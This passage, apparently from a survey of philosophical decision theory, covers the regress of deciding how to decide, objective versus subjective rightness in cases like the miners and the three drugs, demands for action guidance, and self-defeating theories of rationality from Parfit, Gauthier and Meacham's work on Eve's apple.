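Lipman's result removes the inconsistency that worried economists, but it gives the agent little help. The proof shows that a suitable model exists, but not how to build it. It also takes her perceptions as given, and the option that seems best to her may be a terrible one. Lipman adds that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself, so she can never remove all her doubts. The result supports using decision theory to explain behaviour more than using it to guide or assess behaviour.

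### A standard without a calculation

In the same year as Lipman's proof, the philosopher Holly Smith asked in *Deciding How to Decide* (1991) whether there is a regress problem at all. One reason to think there is none is that type II rationality may be a standard rather than a method. The regress assumes that an agent has to *work out* how much to deliberate before she can deliberate rationally. If type II rationality is only a standard, she deliberates rationally if her way of deciding is in fact the best one available after all its costs, including any cost of selecting it. She may have acquired it from her parents, from training or by habit. She has to meet only this outermost standard, and she doesn't have to calculate at any level to do so.

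The view explains how it can be rational to stop thinking, but people can't use it to decide when to stop. It also oddly implies that a person who stops on a whim has deliberated rationally if the whim happens to come at the right moment.

*Normative Uncertainty and Information Value* (Harris, 2021) addresses a related regress, in which people are unsure which moral or decision theory is correct, then unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on. One proposal is to reason up the levels as far as one can. Another, from *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty* (Trammell, 2021), is to look for a single value for each act on which the theories at all the levels converge. Harris objects that both can demand far too much thought. For example, a man on his way to an important presentation who sees a five-cent coin in the street, and is unsure whether to pick it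 up, should not stop to reason about it until he can reason no further.

Harris points out that the man can take the coin, leave it or deliberate further. He must choose one of these at every moment, and should choose whichever seems best given what he thinks so far. Deliberation cannot gain him more than five cents, and it may make him late, so he should stop almost at once. An official who sets environmental policy for millions of people should deliberate for much longer. Harris assumes that people can make a first judgment of what seems best without deliberating, and concedes that anyone who rejects the principle itself may face another regress. The proposal ends the regress by relying on an unexamined judgment, as any procedure that a finite agent can carry out must at some point.

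### Thinking as an act

Bales had answered the old complaint that a utilitarian must calculate whether to calculate, but there is also a more direct reply. If calculating is an act, act utilitarianism already applies to it. Someone who stands on a riverbank working out consequences while a child drowns acts wrongly, because wading in would do more good. Utilitarians need no extra principle about deliberation to reach this verdict, and the person on the bank can comply with act utilitarianism without calculating.

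The thinking and the choice that follows can also differ in whether they meet the standard. If a man spends an hour thinking about the five-cent coin and then correctly leaves it where it is, his choice is right, but he was wrong to spend an hour on it.

This reply has two limits. First, an act-based standard can assess an episode of thinking, or what people do to acquire a habit of thinking, but it doesn't directly assess the habit, because a habit isn't an act that someone performs at a particular moment. Second, the standard counts all the effects of thinking, including those unrelated to the quality of the resulting choice. Railton's John might reason impeccably about his wife's needs and still hurt her by doing so. The way of thinking with the best consequences may therefore be poor reasoning.

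### Heuristics for agents who cannot see far ahead

The difference between good reasoning and beneficial reasoning matters in *Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen 2020). Thorstad and Mogensen first claim that most of an option's expected value usually lies in its effects on the distant future, because so many people may live then. This seems to hold even for getting up early, which might lead to a piece of writing that influences future politicians. But people rarely know whether such effects will be good or bad, so it is unclear how anyone could rationally decide when to get up, and seriously trying to find out would take years.

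They think several obvious remedies fail. Gathering more evidence makes the decision even more demanding, and is itself an act with unknown long-run effects. Assigning exact probabilities makes the choice depend on whether getting up early has a 10⁻¹⁶ or a 10⁻¹⁴ chance of preventing a catastrophe, and people cannot make such fine distinctions. There is also no reason to expect the long-run effects of two options to cancel out exactly.

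Thorstad and Mogensen think it is much clearer how people should decide. Someone with a billion dollars to give away should build detailed models of the long-run effects. Someone with $500 should let a larger organisation decide, or roughly compare a few options. Someone lying in bed should choose quickly and consider only the near future. The last two would be using heuristics, simple rules that ignore some of the available information.

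Part of their case for heuristics is that thought has a cost, as Good had said. They add that using more information can make predictions worse even when thinking is free. Statisticians break down the expected error of a predictive model as follows:

expected error = irreducible error + bias² + variance.

Bias is a tendency to err in one direction, and variance is a tendency to give different answers when fitted to different data. Suppose a model predicts a car's lifetime mileage from its make and design, and someone adds the driver's weight. This barely reduces the bias, but it raises the variance because the model can now fit more of the random noise in the data. A model of the next million years needs many such additions, and nobody can test it against the outcome.

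Thorstad and Mogensen deny that a procedure is rational only when it leads to a rational choice, or only when choosing to use it is rational. If either condition held, people who are clueless about their acts would be equally clueless about their procedures, and this argument would achieve little. Against the first condition, they describe an investor who buys the stock that maximises his expected utility because voices in his head told him to. His choice is substantively rational, but his way of making it is not. Against the second, they cite Derek Parfit's case of a man for whom it is rational to make himself temporarily insane so that a robber cannot coerce him, even though he won't reason well while insane.

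These cases show that one kind of rationality can be present without the other, but they don't establish what makes a procedure rational. Thorstad and Mogensen appeal to the quality of a heuristic's decisions and the effort it saves. But if most of a decision's value lies in the distant future, nobody can observe its quality, and the error formula shows only that a more elaborate model might do worse, not that ignoring the distant future leads to better decisions. In the case of the person lying in bed, the defence therefore depends heavily on the intuition that it is reasonable to decide quickly.

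## Objective rightness, subjective rightness and usable guidance, 1980 to 2021

An act is objectively right if it is best given the facts, and subjectively right if it is best given what the agent believes or has evidence for. A sensible decision that turns out badly can therefore be subjectively right but objectively wrong.

In *Subjective Rightness* (2010), Holly Smith illustrates the difference with two security guards, each in a skyscraper that an aeroplane has just hit. Tom expects the lifts to fail and sends the office workers down the stairs. The stairs take too long and the workers all die when the building collapses, although the lifts would have saved them. Joan also expects the lifts to fail, but she has a grudge against her ex-husband and sends everyone at his firm to the lifts, which carry them to safety. Tom's act was subjectively right and objectively wrong, and Joan's was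 the reverse.

Both guards were mistaken about the facts. An agent who is merely uncertain about them may even know that the sensible act is objectively wrong.

### Acts that are certain not to be best

The law professor Donald Regan gave an early case of this kind in a footnote to *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). Two agents, Whiff and Poof, each have a button. They produce 10 units of good if both push or if neither does, and nothing if only one pushes. Whiff can also choose an override, which produces 9 units whatever Poof does. If Whiff thinks Poof is equally likely to push or not, pushing and not pushing each have an expected value of 5, so Whiff should override. But whatever Poof does, one of Whiff's other options would have been better.

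Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, replaced the buttons with floodgates in a mining accident. Floodwater is rising, and ten men are trapped in one of two shafts, with equal probability. Rescuers must close one of three floodgates before they can find out which shaft the men are in.

| | Men in shaft A | Men in shaft B | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close gate 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
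| Close gate 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Close gate 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Parfit concludes that the rescuers ought to close gate 3, though they can be certain that this is objectively wrong. They could save one more man if they knew where the men were. In a later version by Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane, which *The miners paradox* reproduces, the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft, and one man drowns if they block neither.

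To see why the option with the highest expected value can never be the best one here, compare each act with the best act for each state. Gate 3 falls short by one life wherever the men are. Gate 1 falls short by no lives or by ten, which averages five. As long as the choice has no bearing on which state obtains,

expected shortfall of an act = expected utility of always choosing the best act − expected utility of the act.

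The first term on the right is the same for every act (here, 10), so the act with the highest expected utility always has the smallest expected shortfall. That act may still fall slightly short in every state. Gate 3 has the highest expected utility for any probability between 10 and 90 per cent that the men are in shaft A.

Frank Jackson's 1991 case of the doctor and three drugs has the same structure. Feldman (2006) gives a version in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility* in which one drug will cure Dr Jill's patient with uncomfortable side effects. Of the other two, one would cure him completely and one would kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. Feldman assigns a value of 100 to a complete cure, 75 to the cure with side effects, −50 to no treatment and −100 to death. Each risky drug has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100)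 = 0, compared with 75 for the safe drug, so Jill should prescribe the safe one even though she knows that one of the others would be better.

These cases also refute a natural definition of the subjectively right act as the one most likely to be objectively right. Smith, who traces versions of this definition to Bertrand Russell and J. J. C. Smart, gives a medical case in which following it would be reckless. One drug will partly cure a patient, which is worth 100. Another has an 80 per cent chance of curing him fully, worth 1,000, and a 20 per cent chance of killing him, worth −25,000. The second drug is four times as likely as the first to be the best treatment, but its expected value is 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 25,000 = −4,200, compared with 100 for the first.

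The miners case also raises a puzzle in logic. If the men are in shaft A, the rescuers ought to close gate 1, and if they are in shaft B, gate 2. The men are in one or the other, so it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to close gate 1 or gate 2, even though they ought to close gate 3. Kolodny and MacFarlane responded by rejecting *modus ponens*, the rule that "p" and "if p then q" together entail "q". A less drastic response is to distinguish two senses of "ought". The argument then correctly shows that closing gate 1 or gate 2 is objectively right, which is compatible with closing gate 3 being subjectively right.

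### Where expected utility belongs

Parfit defines subjective rightness by expected value and objective rightness by actual results. He calls objective rightness the theory's ideal but thinks it has little practical importance, because nobody can aim at the truth separately from what they have reason to believe. Other consequentialists drop the objective standard. In *From value to rightness* (2021), Vuko Andrić argues that expected consequences should settle which acts are right. Smith thinks ethics needs both standards.

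The formula for expected utility can express either standard. Wedgwood explains in *Decision-Theoretic Virtue Ethics* that it gives subjective permissibility if its probabilities measure what the agent's evidence supports, and objective permissibility if they measure objective chances. In a case that Wedgwood adapts from Douglas Portmore, a demon tells a darts player that if he throws and misses, an innocent person will die, and if he hits the bullseye, 10,000 people will each get a small reward. The player does not throw. There may be no fact about whether he would have hit the bullseye, only a chance that he would have. If so, even the objective standard has to weigh the outcomes by their probability.

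A third possibility is to keep actual results as the criterion of rightness and recommend expected utility as a guide for people who cannot foresee those results. Feldman finds this view in a textbook by Mark Timmons. The guide does not always lead to objectively right acts, and in the miners case it is certain not to. Its merit is that it minimizes the expected shortfall from the best available result.

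Feldman doubts that the rule of maximizing expected utility is a guide at all. To follow it, Jill would have to list every possible outcome of each option, assign each outcome a value and a probability, then calculate and compare the options' expected utilities. Feldman found at least 24,000 prescription drugs on sale in the United States, so different doses and combinations give Jill millions of options. Each option has thousands of possible outcomes, if an outcome is a complete way the world might go. Letting her use her own opinions instead of the evidence would not help, because she has no opinion about most of these outcomes. Feldman concludes that expected utility is harder to work out than actual utility, which requires only one outcome for each option. Defenders such as Smart admitted that people must often use rough estimates or even toss a coin. Feldman replies that someone who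 aims at the best actual result could do the same.

The strength of Feldman's criticism depends on how much of the calculation a choice requires. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), objects that one can judge which of two acts has the higher expected value without working out the expected value of either. Outcomes that are equally likely on both acts drop out of the comparison. Jill does not need exact probabilities either. A risky drug that cures with probability q is worth 200q − 100, which is less than 75 whenever q is below 0.875. She can therefore prescribe the safe drug as long as she is sure that neither risky drug is more than 87.5 per cent likely to be the cure. She has no comparable shortcut for actual utility, because she does not know which risky drug is the cure. Feldman's criticism still applies when the options are close in expected value, or when people cannot tell which option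 the unknown effects favour, as with the long-run effects of getting up early.

### The demand for guidance

This dispute rests on the idea that a moral theory should be able to guide action. Smith's third guard, Pete, has a moral code that requires him to save the people in his building. He thinks the lifts have an 80 per cent chance of failing and the stairs a 50 per cent chance of being too slow. The code does not cover chances of saving people, so Pete cannot work out from it what to do, though the stairs are clearly the wiser choice.

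Smith distinguishes two ways in which an agent can use a principle. The agent can use it as an internal guide if she would derive an instruction from it should she want to. She can use it as an external guide if, in addition, the act she would choose conforms to the principle. Suppose a driver whose principle is to stop at red lights mistakes a red beer advertisement for a traffic light and stops, though the real light is green. The principle has guided his decision internally but not externally.

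Smith requires only internal usability, because no principle can protect people from every mistake. But she requires it whenever someone has to choose, whatever information, time and intelligence the person has. Smith argues that someone who cannot connect her values to her choice loses part of her autonomy.

A single principle is unlikely to meet this demand, since some people can estimate probabilities and others cannot. Smith concludes that every complete moral theory must include several principles of subjective rightness, layered below the objective standard, for agents in different states of knowledge. A person with good estimates might maximise expected value, while one with no estimates might use a cruder rule, such as avoiding options that could be fatal. Smith also rejects definitions like Parfit's, which depend on what it would be reasonable to believe, because an agent may be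 unable to tell what that is.

Feldman proposed a different, two-level structure in *True and Useful* (2012). The upper level states what makes acts right and need only be true. The lower level is a method people can carry out when they lack the facts. Feldman sets five conditions for a good match between the levels. One is that the advice must be helpful, which rules out "maximise expected utility" for anyone who cannot work out which act does so. Feldman imagines a Moral Guide who is calm and methodical and understands utilitarianism, but has no more factual information than the person asking. That person describes her options in general terms, so someone choosing a number between one and a million, for example, need not consider each number. The Guide then tells her what to do in light of what she knows and her own moral views about how to handle such cases.

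Chappell (2012), in *Action Guidance and Rational Decision Procedures*, objects to that last step. When a reckless person consults the Guide, it accepts their recklessness and advises accordingly. Chappell thinks such a person ought to become less reckless, and that there is no important sense in which they ought to follow through on a bad policy. He compares Smith's and Feldman's proposals to instruction manuals that even the most incompetent reader could follow, and argues that a manual written to suit incompetence will contain instructions to act badly. He would settle for advice that is based on what the evidence supports and that a reasonably competent person can use.

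Smith and Chappell disagree because, in extreme cases, advice cannot both be usable by everyone and correct people's errors. Some people cannot recognise their errors, so advice they can follow has to accept those errors. Smith gives priority to advice that everyone can follow because she wants something to say to every agent who has to choose. Chappell thinks that some people are in no condition to be guided well.

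Andrić sets four conditions for a decision procedure. It should solve the problem of guidance, make people likely in normal circumstances to act as their moral theory requires, be universal in certain respects, and be simple. He holds that Smith's and Feldman's proposals violate these conditions. Smith's theory is obviously hard to call simple because it has many layers of guides, though she could reply that each person needs only one guide at a time.

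Andrić also proposes his own procedure, which he thinks works for every plausible moral theory. Combined with objective consequentialism, however, it leads people to pick at random among their options, and he takes this as a reason to make the criterion itself subjective. The miners case suggests how the random choice arises. Rescuers who cared only about doing the objectively right act would rule out gate 3 and then have no reason to prefer gate 1 to gate 2. But an objective consequentialist also cares how much worse one result is than another, and rescuers who want to fall as little short of the best result as possible will close gate 3. The objection therefore works best against a theory that classes acts only as right or wrong, regardless of how much worse one is than another.

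### Whether guidance is a test of truth

Andrić's argument assumes that difficulty in guiding action counts against a criterion of rightness. *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance* defends a strong form of this assumption. It argues that a normative theory must sometimes be able to guide action correctly, and that no theory could do so if what people ought to do depended on all the facts, including those they cannot know. It concludes that what people ought to do depends only on the facts available to them.

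Chappell (2023), in *The Cluelessness Objection*, rejects the link between guidance and truth. Suppose someone has to pull a magic lever left or right, and knows only that one of the two will save the world. No theory can help this person choose. It would be strange to infer that the fate of the world doesn't matter morally, and a theory that offered advice anyway would be no better for it. Chappell blames the lack of guidance on the circumstances. Ideals that no program could compute can be defended in the same way.

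The lever example shows that a true theory can fail to guide in a particular case. The argument from guidance concerns a theory that fails to guide in every case, so a defender of objective rightness needs a further reply. Parfit replies that objective rightness was never meant to guide choices, because consequentialism also has an account of subjective rightness for that purpose. This reply works if a theory may contain two kinds of "ought", which the argument's supporters dispute. *The value of practical usefulness* (2014) examines a milder position, that a theory can be true without being useful but is better if it is useful.

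### Right choices by bad methods

Objective and subjective rightness are both criteria, and an agent may satisfy either by any method. Subjective rightness is easily mistaken for a decision procedure. Feldman thinks Timmons speaks loosely in this way when he calls the principle of maximising expected utility a procedure. The principle only states a condition that right acts meet.

Feldman describes a doctor who has looked up the possible results of two treatments, with their values and probabilities, and tries to calculate which is better. He has been drinking too much and keeps making mistakes, so he gives up and hands the patient the first bottle he finds in a drawer of free samples. By luck, it is the treatment with the higher expected utility on the evidence in his manuals. His choice is subjectively right by that standard, but he made it in a terrible way. A second doctor checks the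 same kind of calculation twice, but solar radiation has made his calculator malfunction. He prescribes the treatment with the lower expected utility, and his patient recovers completely. He followed a good procedure, but his evidence did not support his choice.

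## Theories of rationality that advise against their own use, 1984 to 2022

Some theories of rationality imply that people will reliably do better, by those theories' own measures, if they are not disposed to choose as the theories prescribe. Parfit examined this possibility at length in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). His main example is the Self-interest Theory, which gives each person one ultimate aim, that his or her own life go as well as possible. Under this theory, it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself, and in risky cases the rational act is the one with the greatest expected benefit to the agent.

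### Self-defeating and self-effacing theories

Parfit calls a theory indirectly self-defeating, for a particular person over a particular period, if trying to achieve the theory's aims would make that person achieve them less well. Sometimes this happens because the person is bad at it. Someone who steals whenever he expects to get away with it may often be caught, but Parfit blames the thief for this, not the theory. Parfit is interested in people who make no such mistakes but still do worse because of their disposition. These people, whom he calls "never self-denying", may often act out of love or on a whim, but they never do what they believe will be worse for themselves.

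In one of Parfit's examples, a purely self-interested man's car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He offers the only other driver a large reward for taking him home, but he can't pay until they arrive. Once he is home, paying would only make him worse off, so he won't pay. He is unable to lie convincingly, which Parfit calls being transparent, so the other driver can tell that he won't keep his promise and leaves him in the desert for the night. The man can't solve the problem by deciding now to pay later, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. The other driver resembles the predictor in Newcomb's problem, since he responds to the man's disposition before the man acts on it.

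A theory of rationality can advise against its own use even when the agent isn't transparent. Parfit's novelist Kate wants above all to write good books. This desire makes her work rewarding, but it also drives her to work until she collapses and becomes depressed. She would be happier if she worked a little less, but she would do so only if she cared much less about her books, and then the work would bore her. If happiness is what makes a life go well, Kate is better off with a desire that sometimes leads her to act against her own interests.

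A self-effacing theory goes further and implies that everyone who accepts it should believe some other theory. The Self-interest Theory would be self-effacing if, for example, everyone were transparent and nobody could become trustworthy without believing that it is rational to keep promises even when doing so is worse for them. They would then have reason to acquire this belief, perhaps by paying a hypnotist. The hypnotist would also have to make them forget the visit, since it is hard to keep a belief while remembering that one acquired it only because it was useful.

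### Schelling's answer to armed robbery

Parfit denies that the Self-interest Theory fails in its own terms in these cases. Under the theory, each person's aim is a good life, and being rational is at most a means to that aim or a part of it, even though the supremely rational disposition is that of someone who is never self-denying. Acquiring a disposition is something people can do, so the theory implies that the traveller should become trustworthy if he can. If he could have and did not, he is stranded because he failed to follow the theory. Parfit compares him to a patient who dies after ignoring a doctor's advice to move to a healthier climate.

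Parfit uses the robbery case that Thorstad and Mogensen cited to argue that a theory can recommend becoming irrational without being absurd. He based the case on the work of Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied threats and bargaining. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens his safe within five minutes. The police are fifteen minutes away. If the man hands over his gold, the robber may kill the whole family so that nobody can report his car. If the man refuses, the robber may kill a child to show that he is serious. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him very irrational. He reels about, telling the robber that he loves his children and asking him to kill them for that reason. Threats and torture no longer work on him, and he seems unlikely to note down a number plate, so the robber's best course is to flee.

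Any plausible theory would recommend taking the drug, but the man's behaviour afterwards is irrational. Parfit calls this combination "rational irrationality". The case also answers the objection that a theory cannot demand the impossible. Whichever plausible theory is true, the man cannot avoid acting irrationally, because he does so either by refusing the drug or under its influence. Kate is in a milder version of this position. She can say that her overwork is irrational but that it would be more irrational to rid herself of the desire that causes it.

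Parfit similarly defends self-effacing theories, arguing that a theory can be true even if nobody ought to believe it. He grants that the truth about rationality would then be "depressingly convoluted", but sees no reason to assume that it must be simple. Critics of CDT later defended that assumption.

### Gauthier's inference

The philosopher David Gauthier drew the opposite conclusion from cases like the traveller's. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that if it is rational to be trustworthy, it is also rational to keep one's promises when the time comes. He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always chooses the act with the highest expected utility. A constrained maximiser does the same except when dealing with other constrained maximisers, with whom she makes and keeps mutually beneficial agreements, even if she could gain by breaking them.

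The prisoner's dilemma shows when constraint pays. The sentences, as before, are one year each if both stay silent, five each if both confess, and none and eight if only one confesses. Suppose that a prisoner knows her partner is a constrained maximiser, and that the partner reads her disposition correctly with probability *r*. The partner stays silent only if he takes her to be a constrained maximiser too. Her expected sentences are

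constrained maximiser: *r* × 1 + (1 − *r*) × 8 = 8 − 7*r* years

straightforward maximiser: *r* × 5 + (1 − *r*) × 0 = 5*r* years.

Constraint is better if *r* is greater than two thirds. If *r* is 0.8, she can expect 2.4 years in prison with constraint and 4 without it. EDT gave the same figures for a prisoner who was 80 per cent confident that the other would choose as she did. But here her disposition affects what her partner does, so CDT also favours acquiring the disposition to constrain herself. Parfit pointed out that it would be better still to seem trustworthy and remain a straightforward maximiser. Gauthier replied that people are too "translucent" to keep up the pretence.

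With some help from Darwall's reading, described below, Gauthier's argument can be set out as follows:

1. A disposition to choose is rational if and only if no other disposition would give the agent more expected utility.
2. Among people who can read one another well enough, constrained maximisation is such a disposition.
3. If a fully rational agent's disposition to choose is rational, the choices that express it are rational too.
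4. Constrained maximisers keep agreements with one another even when breaking them would bring more utility.
5. Therefore, it is rational for such people to keep these agreements even when breaking them would bring more utility.

The conclusion contradicts the ordinary view that a choice is irrational if the agent believes another would serve her better. Gauthier must deny this view. Parfit keeps it, so he must deny premise 3. Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, calls this premise the Inheritance Principle because under it choices inherit their rationality from dispositions. Parfit could accept the principle if a "rational disposition" meant one that leads only to rational acts. But he would then have to deny premise 1, because the disposition with the highest expected utility may lead to some irrational acts.

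### Bombs and coconuts

In Parfit's best-known counterexample to the inference, two transparent people live on a desert island. One has a bomb and has made himself into someone who always carries out his threats. He forces the other to be his slave by threatening to blow up the island. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats, since there is no point in threatening such a person. Then the bomber, in a moment of forgetfulness, threatens to blow them both up unless the former slave hands over a coconut. The former slave refuses, and both die. Parfit thinks it was rational to acquire the disposition to ignore threats, because the risk was small and the benefit great, but irrational to die for a coconut.

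Gauthier at first accepted that the refusal was rational. He later held that it is rational to act on a disposition only if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. Once the bomber makes his fatal threat, the former slave no longer has reason to believe this. Parfit changed the story in response, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001). In the new version, the former slave would have died long ago if he had not learned to ignore threats, and a rescue party has just landed, so he will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. His disposition has still made his life better on the whole, so even Gauthier's revised view implies that he should refuse and die.

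Gauthier could retreat again and say that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it makes one's life go better. This gives the right answer about the coconut, but it undermines his defence of promises. The traveller benefits from being trustworthy while he is asking for a lift. Once he gets home, he would do better to lose the disposition just long enough to keep his money, unless he is negotiating a new agreement at the same time. Parfit challenges Gauthier to find a version of his view that requires the traveller to pay without requiring the islander to die.

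Parfit also revised the robbery case to answer Gauthier's objection that the man's crazy behaviour convinces the robber, and so serves the man's interests and is rational on any view. In the revised case, the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows its effects. While drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. This achieves nothing, but it results from an advantageous disposition, so Gauthier's view implies that it is rational. Darwall thinks Gauthier can answer this case, because Gauthier's argument concerns dispositions to follow a principle and the drugged man is not following one. Darwall's reply does not apply to the coconut case, however, because the islander does follow a principle.

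The same dispute arose over nuclear deterrence. Gauthier argued that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliating, the acts that the policy requires cannot be irrational. David Lewis replied that it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to carry out the retaliation. Parfit adds that the policy's success depends on the intention and not on the retaliation, which never happens if deterrence works. When an advantageous disposition leads to harmful acts, he regards them as unwelcome side effects, which one can accept as part of a worthwhile policy without thinking that they are good in themselves.

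Gauthier also argued from the Self-interest Theory. People who accept that theory would do better to believe his, so by its own standard they should believe his. Shelly Kagan suggested a reply that Parfit also makes in *Reasons and Persons*. If the Self-interest Theory is true, Gauthier's theory is false, because the two are incompatible. If the Self-interest Theory is false, it doesn't matter what it implies people should believe. Gauthier imagined a demon who rewards people for certain beliefs about rationality, and he agreed that these beliefs could be false. Parfit supposes that the demon rewards the belief that an act is rational only if the agent is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. Anyone who could acquire this belief would profit from it, but it would still be false.

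Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, thinks that Kagan and Parfit's dilemma reaches its conclusion too quickly. The Self-interest Theory and Gauthier's theory disagree only about some of the choices in which people respond to one another, and choosing a policy for oneself need not be such a choice. The Self-interest Theory could therefore be right about which policy to adopt even if Gauthier's theory is right overall. This shows that Gauthier's argument can be consistent, but not that the benefits of a policy make each act under it rational. Dean accepts that the significance of self-defeat still needs explaining.

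### Two objections from Gauthier's own premises

Darwall traces the disagreement between Parfit and Gauthier to two ways of building a theory of rationality. Parfit starts with an aim and judges acts and dispositions separately by how well they serve it, so he has no reason to expect the two judgments to agree. Consequentialists do the same when they separate right acts from good motives. Gauthier seems to start with an ideal of a rational person and define rational acts as those such a person would choose. Darwall compares this to Kant, who derived moral principles from an account of the good will.

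But Gauthier also defines the rational person as the one whose dispositions produce the most utility. Darwall asks why producing utility should make a person rational but not an act. Premise 1 is plausible to someone who thinks that rationality serves an end, and premise 3 to someone who thinks that character comes first, but Gauthier needs both. He could define a rational act as one that a rational person would choose. People could still ask whether they should perform that act, and if utility is the ultimate aim, the natural answer is that they should do so only when it maximises utility. Darwall prefers to develop the Kantian approach, with an ideal of the rational person that doesn't depend on any such aim.

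In *Preference's Progress* (MacIntosh 1991), Duncan MacIntosh grants Gauthier's principle but argues that it still permits people to break their agreements. He divides the prisoner's dilemma into stages in which the agents first settle their dispositions, then inspect each other's, and then act. Before the inspection, constrained maximisation has the highest expected utility because it can win the other agent's cooperation. Once the other agent has acted, the only remaining effect of constrained maximisation is to make the agent pass up a gain. Straightforward maximisation is then the better disposition to have, so by Gauthier's principle it is rational to switch to it and defect. If her disposition is permanent, the agent will cooperate, but only because something she can no longer control makes her do so.

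MacIntosh's own solution, in *Two Gauthiers?* (1989), is for people to change what they want. A person may have reason to acquire a strong preference for cooperating with others who share that preference. When she cooperates, she is then doing what she most wants, so her choice is rational by the ordinary standard. This abandons premise 4, because breaking the agreement would no longer bring her more utility. The solution works if utility measures the satisfaction of a person's current preferences, as it does for Gauthier. It helps the Self-interest Theory less, because wanting to keep a promise does not guarantee that keeping it will make one's life go better, as Darwall points out about a similar proposal.

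Dean replies to the point about switching that it is "perverse" to say that the best policy for a situation becomes the wrong one merely because the situation arises. This reply is persuasive if one judges the policy over the whole episode, including the benefits it has already brought, but MacIntosh judges it by what it can still achieve. *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, a later defence of a repaired version of Gauthier's view, holds that intuitions about cases cannot decide between the view and CDT. It recommends asking which theory better serves the purposes for which people actually use the idea of rationality, and argues that CDT serves them less well.

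### Eve's apple and the power to bind oneself

The traveller suffers because another person can read his disposition. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) describes an agent whose own choices ruin her, though each seems rational. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he finishes in a finite time. She may eat whatever she takes, but God will expel her from the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many pieces.

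Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assigns utilities to the case. The first piece is half the apple and worth ½ to Eve, the second is a quarter and worth ¼, and so on, while expulsion is worth −10. Suppose that her choices neither affect one another nor provide evidence about one another. Taking piece *n* then adds 1/2ⁿ to her total whatever she does with the other pieces, because one piece never makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number. Under both CDT and EDT she should therefore take every piece, which leaves her with 1 − 10 = −9. She would have had 0 by taking none and almost 1 by stopping after a hundred.

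Arntzenius and colleagues, who accept CDT, conclude that Eve is rationally required to get herself expelled. Resolving at the start to take only a million pieces does not help, because she will still do better to take the next one when she reaches it. They compare her to an infinite series of advisers in separate cubicles, each responsible for one piece. Adviser 37 cares only about Eve and can't influence the others, so he should tell her to take piece 37. Eve needs a way to bind herself, so that a choice she makes now fixes her later ones. Arntzenius and colleagues write that people who lack this ability may suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

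Meacham distinguishes two meanings of binding. The first is strength of will, the ability to make a plan and carry it out. This would not help an agent who always follows standard decision theory, since she would have to violate the theory to carry out the plan. Arntzenius and colleagues must therefore mean the second, an extra option, such as an act that takes Eve directly to the outcome of accepting exactly a hundred pieces. The drug in Schelling's case gives the man a similar extra option.

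Meacham then states the general principle behind their defence, which is that a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. This principle is awkward for CDT's defenders, who often answer the charge that two-boxers end up poor by describing cases in which followers of EDT end up poor too. One such case is a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, in which both theories recommend taking both boxes whatever the agent sees.

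Arntzenius gives another case, in which someone bets on ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. A follower of CDT ignores the prediction and bets on the Yankees, with an expected gain of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 a game. A follower of EDT always bets on the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays more and a losing one costs less. Over ten games, the CDT follower can expect to gain $7 and the EDT follower to lose $7.

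In both cases, a follower of EDT would bind herself in advance if she could, and so avoid the loss. Under the principle, then, the loss doesn't count against EDT. The principle gives no such defense of CDT in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor makes the forecast before the agent is born. A follower of CDT can't affect that forecast by binding herself, so she still takes both boxes and ends up poor.

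Meacham rejects the principle. Saying that Eve would be fine if she could bind herself describes a different situation, and does not make the theory's advice any better in the one she is in. Meacham also describes a theory that can save her without binding, called cohesive decision theory, so her inability to bind herself is not a good excuse for a theory that fails her. Cohesive decision theory tells an agent to find the strategy with the highest expected utility by her initial beliefs and values, and then to perform whatever act that strategy prescribes now. No strategy is best for Eve, since she could always take one more piece, so Meacham lets her use one that comes very close. She may then stop after a large finite number of pieces.

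Cohesive decision theory, like Gauthier's theory, does not require each act to have the highest expected utility at the time, so it seems to face the coconut case too. If ignoring every threat was the islander's best strategy at the outset, the theory presumably requires him to refuse and die. Meacham replies to a related complaint, that people should act on their current beliefs and not their initial ones. He argues that the strategy already takes account of what the agent has learned, because it specifies what to do in each state of belief. He adds that anyone who insists that a reasonable act must maximise expected utility by current beliefs is assuming that standard decision theory is correct.

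Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, draw a different lesson from cases like Eve's. Philosophers often argue that certain preferences are irrational because someone who has them would accept a series of trades that is sure to leave her worse off. The same argument applies to the agents in these cases, but their preferences have no obvious defect. Bartha and colleagues conclude that such arguments are invalid if binding and other proposed solutions fail. A predictable loss would then not be enough to show that an agent is irrational.

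### Judging acts and procedures over the same period

Saving for retirement is a less exotic version of Eve's problem. Each month's contribution makes little difference, so a person may always prefer to spend the money now and save later. Andreou (2022), in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, discusses whether she can rationally be resolute, that is, stick to a plan when her current preferences favour abandoning it. Some arguments for resoluteness start by comparing ways of deliberating. The saver may do better with a procedure that lets a plan override her current preferences than with one that does not, and if so, according to these arguments, it is rational for her to act as the better procedure directs.

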